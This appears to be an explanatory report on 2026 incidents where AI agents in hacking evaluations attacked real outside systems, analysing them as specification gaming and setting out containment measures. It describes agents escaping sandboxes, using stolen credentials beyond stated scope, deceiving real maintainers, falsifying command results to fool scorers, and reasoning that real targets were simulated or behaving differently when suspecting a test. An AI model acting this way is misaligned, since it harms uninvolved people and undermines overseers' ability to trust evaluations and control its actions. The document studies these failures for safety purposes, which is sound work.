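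The reasons that Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was staged are harder to excuse. A piece of evidence E should change the odds of that only according to

odds after = odds before × P(E if staged) / P(E if real)

If E is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file that gives instructions to Claude. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant, so its presence is almost no evidence of whether the maintainer is real. In 21 percent, the model cited the project's resemblance to the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12 percent, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of fakery, as it had in the PyPI incident.

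Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. They had no access to details of the training and describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

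### Better training or suspicion of a test

Because the replays start in the middle of an attack, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how often models would begin one. Each challenge opens with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
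|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Some of the low figures may be underestimates. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-5.5 never delivered anything, but its main stated reason for holding back was that the attack looked impractical. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same reason, while the other five models more often wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

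Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. Anthropic's September study gives this some experimental support, since adding alignment tasks to a model's training reduced biased reasoning. AISI accepts that the rates fell but says it cannot tell whether the cause was better alignment or greater awareness of being tested.

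If a model thinks that the websites are fake, it may attack because no one can get hurt, and the test then overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves well because it suspects that someone is testing its alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often, and were also much better at identifying the purpose of the test when asked.

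A simple calculation gives an idea of what test awareness would have to explain. Suppose a newer model is exactly as willing to attack as Mythos 5, but never does so when it suspects an alignment test. If it suspects one in a fraction q of its runs, its overall rate is

0.60 × (1 − q)

For awareness alone to explain the drop, q must be about 98 percent for Opus 5, whose rate was 1 percent, and over 99 percent for Mythos 5.1. These models would have had to suspect a test in nearly every run. That is unlikely but possible, because a model does not always write down what it suspects. The models would need to suspect fewer runs if better training also contributed. If training had cut a model's willingness to attack from 60 to 10 percent, for example, suspicion in 90 percent of runs would lower its rate to 1 percent.

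The replays are a reason to be cautious about how much training helped. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only one of 300 fresh runs, but it often continued the attack when it started from Mythos 5's summary. The improvement may do more to keep a model from starting an attack than to make it stop one already under way. Opus 5.5 held back in both experiments, but Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that it wrote more often about possibly being in an alignment test, and they think this may partly explain its good behaviour.

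Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each release, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported the increase in September, around the time of Astra's release. But in 89 percent of its runs, Astra correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. It may have attacked because it recognised the simulation, and its rate on the real internet could be lower. AISI replies that the attacks were still outside the scope of Astra's task.

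AISI recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 said that a real maintainer was simulated, and OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of a sample of their ordinary work inside the company. AISI's advice is sensible for testers who want to avoid false reassurance, but it does not help with a model that behaves well because it suspects a test, since there is no bad behaviour to record.

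An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing only what a model believes about the test. The small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 described earlier did this, and awareness had a large effect. The reverse experiment, making a test so realistic that the newer models stop suspecting it, is harder. AISI left Astra out of its main replay results because the model recognized the simulation too often, and AISI is working on more realistic simulations.

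AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most testing around the start of October under tighter controls. In the meantime, Anthropic withheld its newest model from AISI's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

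## How the cases are classified, and whether specification gaming explains them

Researchers have published several definitions and classifications of specification gaming, which divide the cases differently. The choice of definition partly determines whether specification gaming explains both a boat that circles a lagoon for points and an agent that poses as a code reviewer on GitHub, which seem to have little in common.

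### When a proxy reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two rewards: a proxy, which the agent learns to increase, and a true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

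J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because raising its score never reduces the number of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

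Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how large they are. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy scores a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, higher than a clean kitchen.

This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some informative proxy is unhackable without simply copying the true ranking. This result no longer holds if the robot may also act at random.

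In an example with invented numbers, a camera scores the robot's work. Cleaning everything earns a proxy reward of 10 from the camera and a true reward of 10. Tidying only what the camera can see earns 8 and 5, and doing nothing earns 0 and 0. Both rewards rank these three policies in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable among them. A fourth policy has the robot toss a weighted coin each morning, so that it cleans everything on 60 percent of days and does nothing on the others. This policy averages 6 on both rewards. Switching from the coin to tidying for the camera raises the proxy reward from 6 to 8 but lowers the true reward from 6 to 5, so adding the coin policy makes the proxy hackable.

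Any coin that comes up "clean" between 50 and 80 percent of the time would work. The problem disappears only if tidying for the camera scores the same fraction of the way from the worst policy to the best on both scales, say at 5 and 5. If this must hold for every policy, the proxy has to be the true reward on a different scale. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when the agent may use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same score and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. The result still holds for agents limited to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to almost deterministic ones.

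Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because a proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if no learner would ever move from one to the other. A dishwashing robot that stopped climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, and that possibility alone makes the proxy hackable. They note that a hackable proxy is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem helps explain why testers who close one loophole keep finding others, but it cannot explain why Mythos 5 sometimes acted out of scope in the UK test while five other models never did, since all six worked under the same kind of score.

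*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition which almost every proxy fails is too restrictive, and proposes one with two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. This excludes cases such as the true reward with a minus sign in front, which nobody would have used as a proxy. Hacking then occurs if the best policy for the proxy does worse than the reference policy by the true reward:

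J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that a reward repaired by its method is not hackable in this sense.

A threshold also fits ordinary judgement about the cases better. If the reference is an agent that tries honestly and gives up when it fails, an agent that copies a flag from a website does somewhat worse, because it spoils a measurement, and an agent that breaks into a company does much worse. To apply the definition, someone must still choose the reference policy and put a value on the harm, which is difficult outside a toy environment.

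### Corrupted rewards and tampering

A proxy can also go wrong because of a fault in how the agent receives its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models agents whose observed reward differs from the true one because of sensory errors or software bugs. Such an agent may prefer a state where an error makes the observed reward the maximum, although the true reward is small. Feldt's simulated bombers fit this model closely, since a number too large for the simulator registered as a perfect landing.

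Everitt and colleagues found that traditional learning methods do badly in this setting, even under strong simplifying assumptions. They studied two partial remedies. Giving the agent richer data about the reward can sometimes fully expose a systematic sensory error, and adding some randomness to its choices can keep it from pursuing a false maximum too hard.

In reward tampering, the agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, much as GenProg did when it deleted the correct answers. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the line between tampering and other gaming imprecise, because a designer could in principle write a reward function that forbids any tampering whose effects it can detect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests instead that tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in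 which an agent learns the wrong goal. The same act can therefore be classified differently in different papers.

The attack on Hugging Face alone spans several categories. The agents that calculated their own flags had found a weakness in the proxy. Agents also tried to tamper with the evidence they thought the scorer would read, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently small tests. Other agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and tried to get the system to load those instead, which would have changed the task itself. Breaking into Hugging Face was mostly a search for information that might help with these other methods, and did not directly involve any of them.

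### Specification problems and robustness problems

Like Skalse and colleagues, Leike and colleagues compare two functions, but they use the comparison to sort safety problems. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, they call a problem a specification problem if the visible reward differs from the hidden performance function, and a robustness problem if the two are identical but the agent still behaves unsafely.

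| Specification problems | Robustness problems |
|---|---|
| Gaming the reward | Acting badly when conditions differ from training |
| Causing unwanted side effects | Failing to cope with friendly or hostile agents |
| Avoiding or seeking interruption | Modifying oneself harmfully |
| Behaving differently without a supervisor | Breaking safety limits while exploring |

The side-effects problem is closer to the attacks of 2026 than the boat race is, because its reward has no term for the damage the agent does, just as a flag scorer has no term for damage to a stranger's database. In its gridworld, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, but a box blocks the way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a longer route leaves it movable. The hidden performance function subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner. If the longer route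 takes two extra steps, the short one earns 2 more points of reward but scores 8 fewer on performance.

The comparison is imperfect because the gridworld agent only pushes the box out of its way, whereas the harm Mythos 5 did, deceiving a maintainer, was part of its plan for reaching its flag.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that specification problems can seem unfair to the agent, which is judged by a function it never observes. They answer that such situations are likely in the real world and that algorithms might still find the right solution. The complaint is weaker for a language model because, unlike a gridworld agent, it has learned from human writing that people object to burglary and fraud.

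The Claude exercises also raised a problem of robustness to changed conditions. Their designers meant the models to work in a closed environment, but the models encountered the open internet. A model that behaved acceptably in the closed version might do so only because it could not harm anything there.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also behave badly after training on a correct specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that learn an unintended goal which works well in training, then pursue it competently in new situations where it works badly. The usual example, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also gives, is an agent that earns reward only for collecting a coin. In training, the agent nearly always gets the coin when it reaches the end of the level, so it learns to head for the end, and it still does this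 when reaching the end no longer gets it the coin.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could earn reward by following an expert agent that visited them in that order. The researchers later replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still followed, even though it could observe that it was receiving negative reward.

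Their language-model example involves no reward. They showed DeepMind's Gopher ten examples of asking for the values of an expression's two unknown variables and then evaluating it. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation, where an agent acts incompetently in new conditions. The difference affects the remedy, because a better model of the world helps an incompetent agent but may make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. The agents of 2026 were mostly competent. They found accounts, wrote working attacks and recovered from setbacks, which is hard to attribute to confusion alone.

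One way to tell gaming from misgeneralisation is to check whether the behaviour raises the score. The boat's score rose as it circled, while the sphere-visiting agent's reward fell as it followed the wrong guide. By this test, the 2026 attacks resemble the boat less than one might expect. The attack on Hugging Face had not raised the agents' scores, Mythos 5 ran out of time, and Opus 4.7 was still guessing which user was the flag a few actions before its transcript ended. But the test is not decisive, because a failed attempt at gaming doesn't raise the score either.

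*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a wrong specification and a wrong generalisation can occur together. This may best describe the case of OpenAI's internal model. Training had rewarded the model for copying a library it was supposed to rebuild, which is ordinary specification gaming. If the model learned from this to look for a way around any obstacle, then applying that lesson in a test that gave no reward for breaking into Hugging Face was a wrong generalisation.

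### The cases compared

The next table lists the main cases. The four Claude models have separate rows because they interpreted their situations so differently. Each belief in the table is one the agent stated or its behaviour suggested.

| Case | What the agent exploited | Stated rule | Apparent belief | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Targets that reappeared | None | No sign of any | Nobody |
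| Games and simulated physics | Software faults and loose scoring rules | Only what the program enforced | No sign of any | Mainly the researchers, and rival students in one contest |
| Chess | Game files or a nearby chess engine | To win; later tests also mentioned ability | Winning need not be fair, or the engine was allowed | Nobody outside the test |
| Cheating in evaluations | Published answers, weak scorers, systems other than the target | Varied by test | Often that the task allowed it | Evaluators, whose results became less reliable |
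| Hugging Face | Real security flaws and exposed credentials | Use only the specified flaw | Out of scope, but useful for passing | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A poorly protected site with the target's name | No scope given | Real, but permitted | A company and its users |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository and leaked credentials | No scope given | Simulated, against the evidence | PyPI and security companies |
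| Claude research model | Neighbouring machines | No scope given | A replica of the internet, until near the end | A third party |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's machine and a stored password | No scope given | Part of the exercise | A third party and one person whose data it read |
| UK test | Public accounts and the trust of maintainers | Some systems in and out of scope | Unclear; the model wrote of "personas" | Maintainers and a member of the public |

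The entry for the UK test combines several accounts. OpenAI reports that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that were not. AISI says it set no explicit limits on what agents could do online, so the prompt defined a scope but gave little guidance on conduct online. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people".

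Attacks were not smaller where the rules were clearer. OpenAI's agents had an explicit instruction, but hundreds of them joined the largest attack in the table. None of the four Claude models had a stated scope, and one of them repeatedly tried to give up. The table can't show how much a rule would have helped in any one case, because the models, tasks and running times also differed.

### The argument that the attacks were specification gaming

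The argument assumes that the scorers gave credit for a flag however the agent obtained it, that the limits the testers intended were missing from the score and often from the prompt, and that the agents were pursuing the score. If all three are true, the attacks have the same cause as the flipped Lego block, and they did more damage only because the agents could reach more systems.

The premise about the scorers is true of OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, but the agents there did not believe it. They expected a judge to check their methods, so they were gaming a specification that existed only in their reasoning.

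The premise about missing limits fits the Claude incidents best. It fits the attack on Hugging Face only if "specification" means the score alone. If it also includes the written instructions, the agents violated both the letter and the purpose of the specification, and one could reasonably call that plain disobedience. Still, following the instructions did not count toward the score, and an agent trained mainly on scores may have learned that an instruction matters only if someone checks it.

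As for pursuing the score, Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, though the early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon that task. OpenAI's agents are a harder case because some were pursuing other agents' scores, and the boat did nothing equivalent. Wijk and colleagues report that these agents set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the message board after they had submitted their answers and shut down, which one agent called altruistic.

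Some agents also knew that they were out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another declined to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials. Their behaviour can still be specification gaming, which doesn't require ignorance. A student who copies homework usually knows what the teacher wants, and o1-preview wrote out its reasons for tampering with the chess match. A critic can still object that an agent that recognises a limit and crosses it is not exploiting a gap in its instructions. Knowledge of the limit also leaves more to explain. The boat's reward fully explains its circling, because the boat had no concept of finishing the race that it could disregard. But when an agent writes down a limit and then ignores it, a description of the scorer doesn't explain why the agent gave the limit little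 weight.

Another objection concerns the agents that said they were in a simulation. If Mythos 5 believed this, it made a factual mistake. It may even have been following the intended solution, which would not be specification gaming even if the model carried it out on a real system. According to a document in its exercise, a user of the target would periodically install a package that nobody had yet registered. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers meant the model to use this, but considers it plausible.

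The research model's replies suggest, however, that its goal shaped its belief about whether the target was real. Anthropic asked it whether it would go on if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no 225 times out of 300, but in 210 of those cases it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plans. When the researchers showed it only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the targets in front of it, but it always began looking for others that might be simulated. The objection has some force, because the model's beliefs about reality affected which systems it attacked, but it kept looking for a way to finish the task whatever it believed.

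The objection also applies to only some of the incidents. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning passages, but it never treated them as simulated.

People made mistakes in every one of these tests, but that does not rule out specification gaming, because human error is part of nearly every case of it. In the Lego example, someone forgot to require that the block be the right way up. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind count mistaken assumptions about the environment among the main difficulties of specifying a task, alongside capturing what the designer wants and preventing tampering. Anthropic's assumption that the connection was closed is one of these, and Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.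 The mistake explains how Claude reached a real company, but not why Claude attacked it. Mistaken assumptions of this kind explain less about OpenAI's agents, which had to break out, or about the UK test, where AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

The remaining objection is that breaking into a stranger's system is morally wrong whatever the task permits, and that calling it gaming makes it sound like a clever move in a badly designed puzzle. This is a fair complaint about tone, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because a faulty score can cause a break-in without excusing the model's behaviour or its developers' carelessness.

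The objection does point to a limit on what a better specification could achieve. No designer could list every wrong an agent should avoid, and Leike and colleagues call attempts to write down all such constraints laborious and brittle. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorem that the reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if it is treated as a proxy for people's broad values. They suggest that alternatives to maximising a reward, such as imitating people, may be more promising, but warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition.

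Specification gaming therefore accounts for the pressure to obtain a flag by another route after the intended one had failed, and for the absence of any penalty for harming outsiders. It explains less well why some agents overrode limits they had recognised, and why models differed so much in similar tests. Both depend on what each model had learned before the test began.

### Reachable machines and permitted machines

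In the game cases, unlike the later ones, everything the agent can reach is part of the game. A reinforcement learning problem is defined partly by a set of states and a set of actions, and every policy works within them. The lagoon in CoastRunners is among those states, so the boat needs no permission to enter it. The same is true of the edge of the pyramid in Q\*bert. A designer who dislikes the result can change the game, but the agent has not gone anywhere it had no right to be.

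Being able to reach a machine on a network doesn't establish who owns it or whether the owner agreed to a test. Permission comes from a person, and an agent usually can't detect it by probing the machine.

Opus 4.7 made this mistake. Anthropic found that it took the real company to be in scope because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47 percent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27 percent to something built for the exercise, and 25 percent to a real company with no connection to it. Misunderstanding a video game does little harm, but a one-in-four chance of attacking an uninvolved business should have been enough to make the model stop and ask.

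Training could produce this mistake in the same way that it produced the agent that ran past the coin. In a properly sealed exercise, every machine within reach belongs to the exercise, so a model that learns to attack whatever it can reach behaves the same, and earns the same reward, as one that learns to attack only what it has permission to attack. Their behavior would differ only if the exercise had an opening to the outside. This is a conjecture about how the models learned, and it fits Opus 4.7 better than it fits OpenAI's agents, many of which wrote that Hugging Face was off limits.

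An experiment could test whether agents attack outside machines because they confuse being able to reach a machine with having permission to touch it. Developers could train one copy of a model in a sealed exercise containing machines it can reach but has no permission to touch, and another copy without such machines. They could then compare how the two copies treat outside machines in a new simulation. If the copy trained with forbidden machines left outside machines alone even when its task was impossible, the confusion would be a large part of the cause. If it attacked them as often as the other copy did, the pressure to finish the task would be the better explanation.

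## Containing evaluations when real systems can be reached

When the CoastRunners boat circled for points, OpenAI could restart the game and lose only computing time. Restarting an exercise did not restore the account that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted from a real company's systems, or recall the package that Mythos 5 had published, which 15 outside systems had already run. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what AISI's agents had left there and to notify the users those agents had contacted.

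### Harm to people outside the test

The outsiders in these incidents had not agreed to any risk of damage and could not call off the test, unlike a company that hires specialists to attack its network. The maintainers in the UK test had to judge whether the people writing to them were genuine, without knowing that a government body was running an exercise. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person.

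Some outsiders learned of the harm only months later. Anthropic did not find intrusions from April until July, or one from January until August. The first two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His point is hard to dispute, because Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

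A victim that notices an intrusion has to investigate without knowing that the attacker came from a test. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement, and its security team tried to analyse the logs with Claude models. The attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards, but the providers' full safeguards blocked the team's requests because the logs contained attack commands, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This delayed the team, which turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own hardware.

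### Who answers for an agent's intrusion

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law on breaking into computers. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that a company could face criminal charges and civil claims under the Act if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. The firm bases the criminal theory on a provision about recklessness.

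That provision covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. A prosecutor would therefore have to show more than carelessness about the damage. OpenAI intended its agents to attack a test machine, not Hugging Face, and a court would have to decide whether the agents' deliberate access counts as the company's. The Act's right to sue also depends on a violation, so civil claims under it raise the same question. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, made a similar point about the need to hack a website "knowingly" in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

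Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. The UW Tech Policy Lab quotes him as saying that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Courts often require less for recklessness, only that the defendant consciously took a serious and unjustified risk. By that standard, a developer that knew its models tended to leave their sandboxes would face more legal risk than Calo suggests.

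Suing for negligence looks easier for victims. They would have to show that a developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that each new incident makes foreseeability easier to argue, and Calo said much the same. By this reasoning, anyone testing hacking agents had fair warning from 21 July, four days before the UK test began.

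A negligence case would still have to divide responsibility among the developer that trained the model, the supplier that built the exercise and whoever was supposed to check the connection. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a good way to run a review but does not settle who would have to pay. The risk also extends beyond AI developers. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, warns that any organisation's own agents may break the law while pursuing a legitimate task, in ways nobody anticipated or authorised.

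Under strict liability, it would not matter whether precautions were adequate. An article in Tech Policy Press compares advanced AI to dynamite blasting, where American courts hold the blaster liable for damage from stray debris however careful the work was. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* takes a similar view: "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next."

In September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged a Senate subcommittee to consider a narrower rule that would impose strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). No one has reported such harm from the incidents of 2026, so victims like Hugging Face would probably still have to rely on other laws. Ohm thought some existing laws might apply, but expected "a lot of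 confusing case law".

On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. It asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### What evaluators rely on

Anthropic concluded in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The next table lists six measures that evaluators can combine.

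| Measure | Where it was missing or failed | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Open by mistake in the Claude exercises; broken by OpenAI's agents | All outside harm, while it holds | Escape through a flaw nobody knows about |
| Limited network access | UK test | Contact with sites the task doesn't need | Misuse of the sites it does need |
| Stated scope | Claude exercises | Honest mistakes about what is permitted | Attacks by a model that disregards the limit |
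| Live monitoring | OpenAI, Claude and UK tests | Attacks that go on for hours or days | Harm that the monitor fails to recognise |
| Check that the task can be solved | ExploitGym and some UK runs | Pressure from a task with no solution | Repeated failure at a very hard task |
| A way to stop | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Harm by a model that tries to quit | Harm by a model that carries on |

A calculation with invented numbers shows the value of a second layer. Suppose agents try to act outside the exercise in 1 percent of runs, and the connection is open by mistake in 1 percent. If these are independent, an agent reaches a real system in one run in 10,000, or about 14 times in the 141,000 runs that Anthropic first searched. A live monitor that stops nine attempts in ten would reduce that to about 1.4.

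The benefit is smaller if the layers fail together. Mythos 5's reasoning led one of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If half of all attempts came with reasoning that always got past the live monitor, and the monitor still caught nine in ten of the rest, about eight attempts would get through. An evaluator needs to know how often a monitor fails in runs where the model is already attacking, because that rate may be much higher than the monitor's average failure rate.

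### Isolation and network access

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but its agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI has since built more controls meant to prevent one compromised service from giving an agent access to the internet or the rest of the company's network. It is also using its own models to test these boundaries continuously.

Anthropic's post of 31 August sets similar rules for itself and for every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. A cyber evaluation should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model being tested. The evaluator should verify this before each evaluation. Before that, the evaluator should have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if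 it succeeds. Anthropic recommends testing for escapes at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a short trial could easily miss a rare escape.

A trial shows only that the model failed to escape in that trial. A more capable model, or the same model with more time, may still escape.

Anthropic also scanned recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox. These small flaws are useful warnings, and Anthropic is working to fix them.

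AISI already used finer network controls outside its cyber ranges and is now adding them to the ranges, with the aim of preserving as much realism as possible. It also requires staff to justify internet access each time. Controlling access is difficult with a site like GitHub, because agents may need tools from it but real people also work there. Letting agents download from GitHub but not post to it would have blocked the malicious proposal in the UK test and left most of the tools available.

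### Scope written as an instruction

Anthropic now requires every prompt to list the permitted targets, actions and network limits. It also requires evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access").

In a sealed sandbox, telling a model that it has no internet access has the same effect as telling it not to use the internet. If the connection is open by mistake, the claim is false, and a model that believes the claim has a reason to treat every real website as a simulation. The instruction still applies, and a working connection gives the model no reason to doubt it. Given the instruction, Mythos 5 might still have found other reasons to think its surroundings were staged, but it would have had to break a rule to continue.

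Scope statements take little effort to write, and the earlier chess and office tests suggest that they often help. They can't be the main protection, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face despite an instruction to use only the specified flaw.

### Live monitoring and who can stop a test

Before the July attack, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not monitor these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so this result may overstate how well they work.

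Alerts are also useful only if someone acts on them. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let an ExploitGym test continue after an alert. Under a new OpenAI rule, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That limit is much shorter than the 13 hours the agents took to gain control across Hugging Face's servers, but the rule would have helped in June only if the system had rated that alert among the most severe.

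When Anthropic's new, stricter classifier flags an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. It also found that the classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. In his letter of 2 September, Casar objected to an earlier version of this claim because nobody outside the company could check it while Anthropic withheld the logs. A week later Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now examine one of the incidents.

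Monitoring by the evaluator cannot fully replace the safeguards on a released model, because the evaluator has to allow some attacks. A released model's classifier can block nearly any attempt to break into a computer, but a monitor for a hacking exercise must let the agent attack the intended target while stopping the same attack on anyone else. The monitor can do this reliably only if it has an accurate description of the scope, which is another reason to write the scope down.

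### Solvable tasks and a way out

AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route, and Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm before a run that a challenge can be solved in principle. Such checks would have caught the faulty UK instructions, but not the problem in the run with Anthropic's internal research model, because its target was working at the start and shut down after 24 hours.

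Checking many tasks is also hard. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty, including some that were broken or open to reward hacking. In some cases human reviewers wrongly dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in use longer.

Requiring a known solution for every task conflicts with the purpose of the most difficult benchmarks, because the evaluator then cannot measure abilities beyond those that people or earlier models have already demonstrated. A developer would learn something important if its model solved one of ExploitGym's unsolved tasks.

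Giving the model a way to stop is more useful in that situation, because the model can use it whether or not the task has a solution. The stop command has to work, though, and the abort command in the early Claude Opus 4.6 run did not. OpenAI is adding training that rewards models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic's August rules for evaluators have four headings (isolation, checks before a run, scope and monitoring), but none specifically for a way to stop.

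However, a model that can quit without penalty might give up on a task it could have solved with another ten hours of work, and the developer would then underestimate the model's abilities. Evaluators could reduce this problem by letting the model quit only after a minimum effort, or by counting early exits separately from failures.

### Realistic access and the safety of outsiders

AISI gave its agents internet access because human attackers have it, and the aim was to measure what the agents could really do. If a test without internet access makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it with weak safeguards, which may put many more people at risk than any test would. AISI also argues that its job is to uncover this sort of behaviour before release.

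AISI calls the UK test a controlled evaluation, which is a fair description of the simulated network but not of the agents' access to GitHub. The agents acted there for three days before anyone at AISI noticed. The people the test put at risk also had no say in whether the knowledge was worth that risk.

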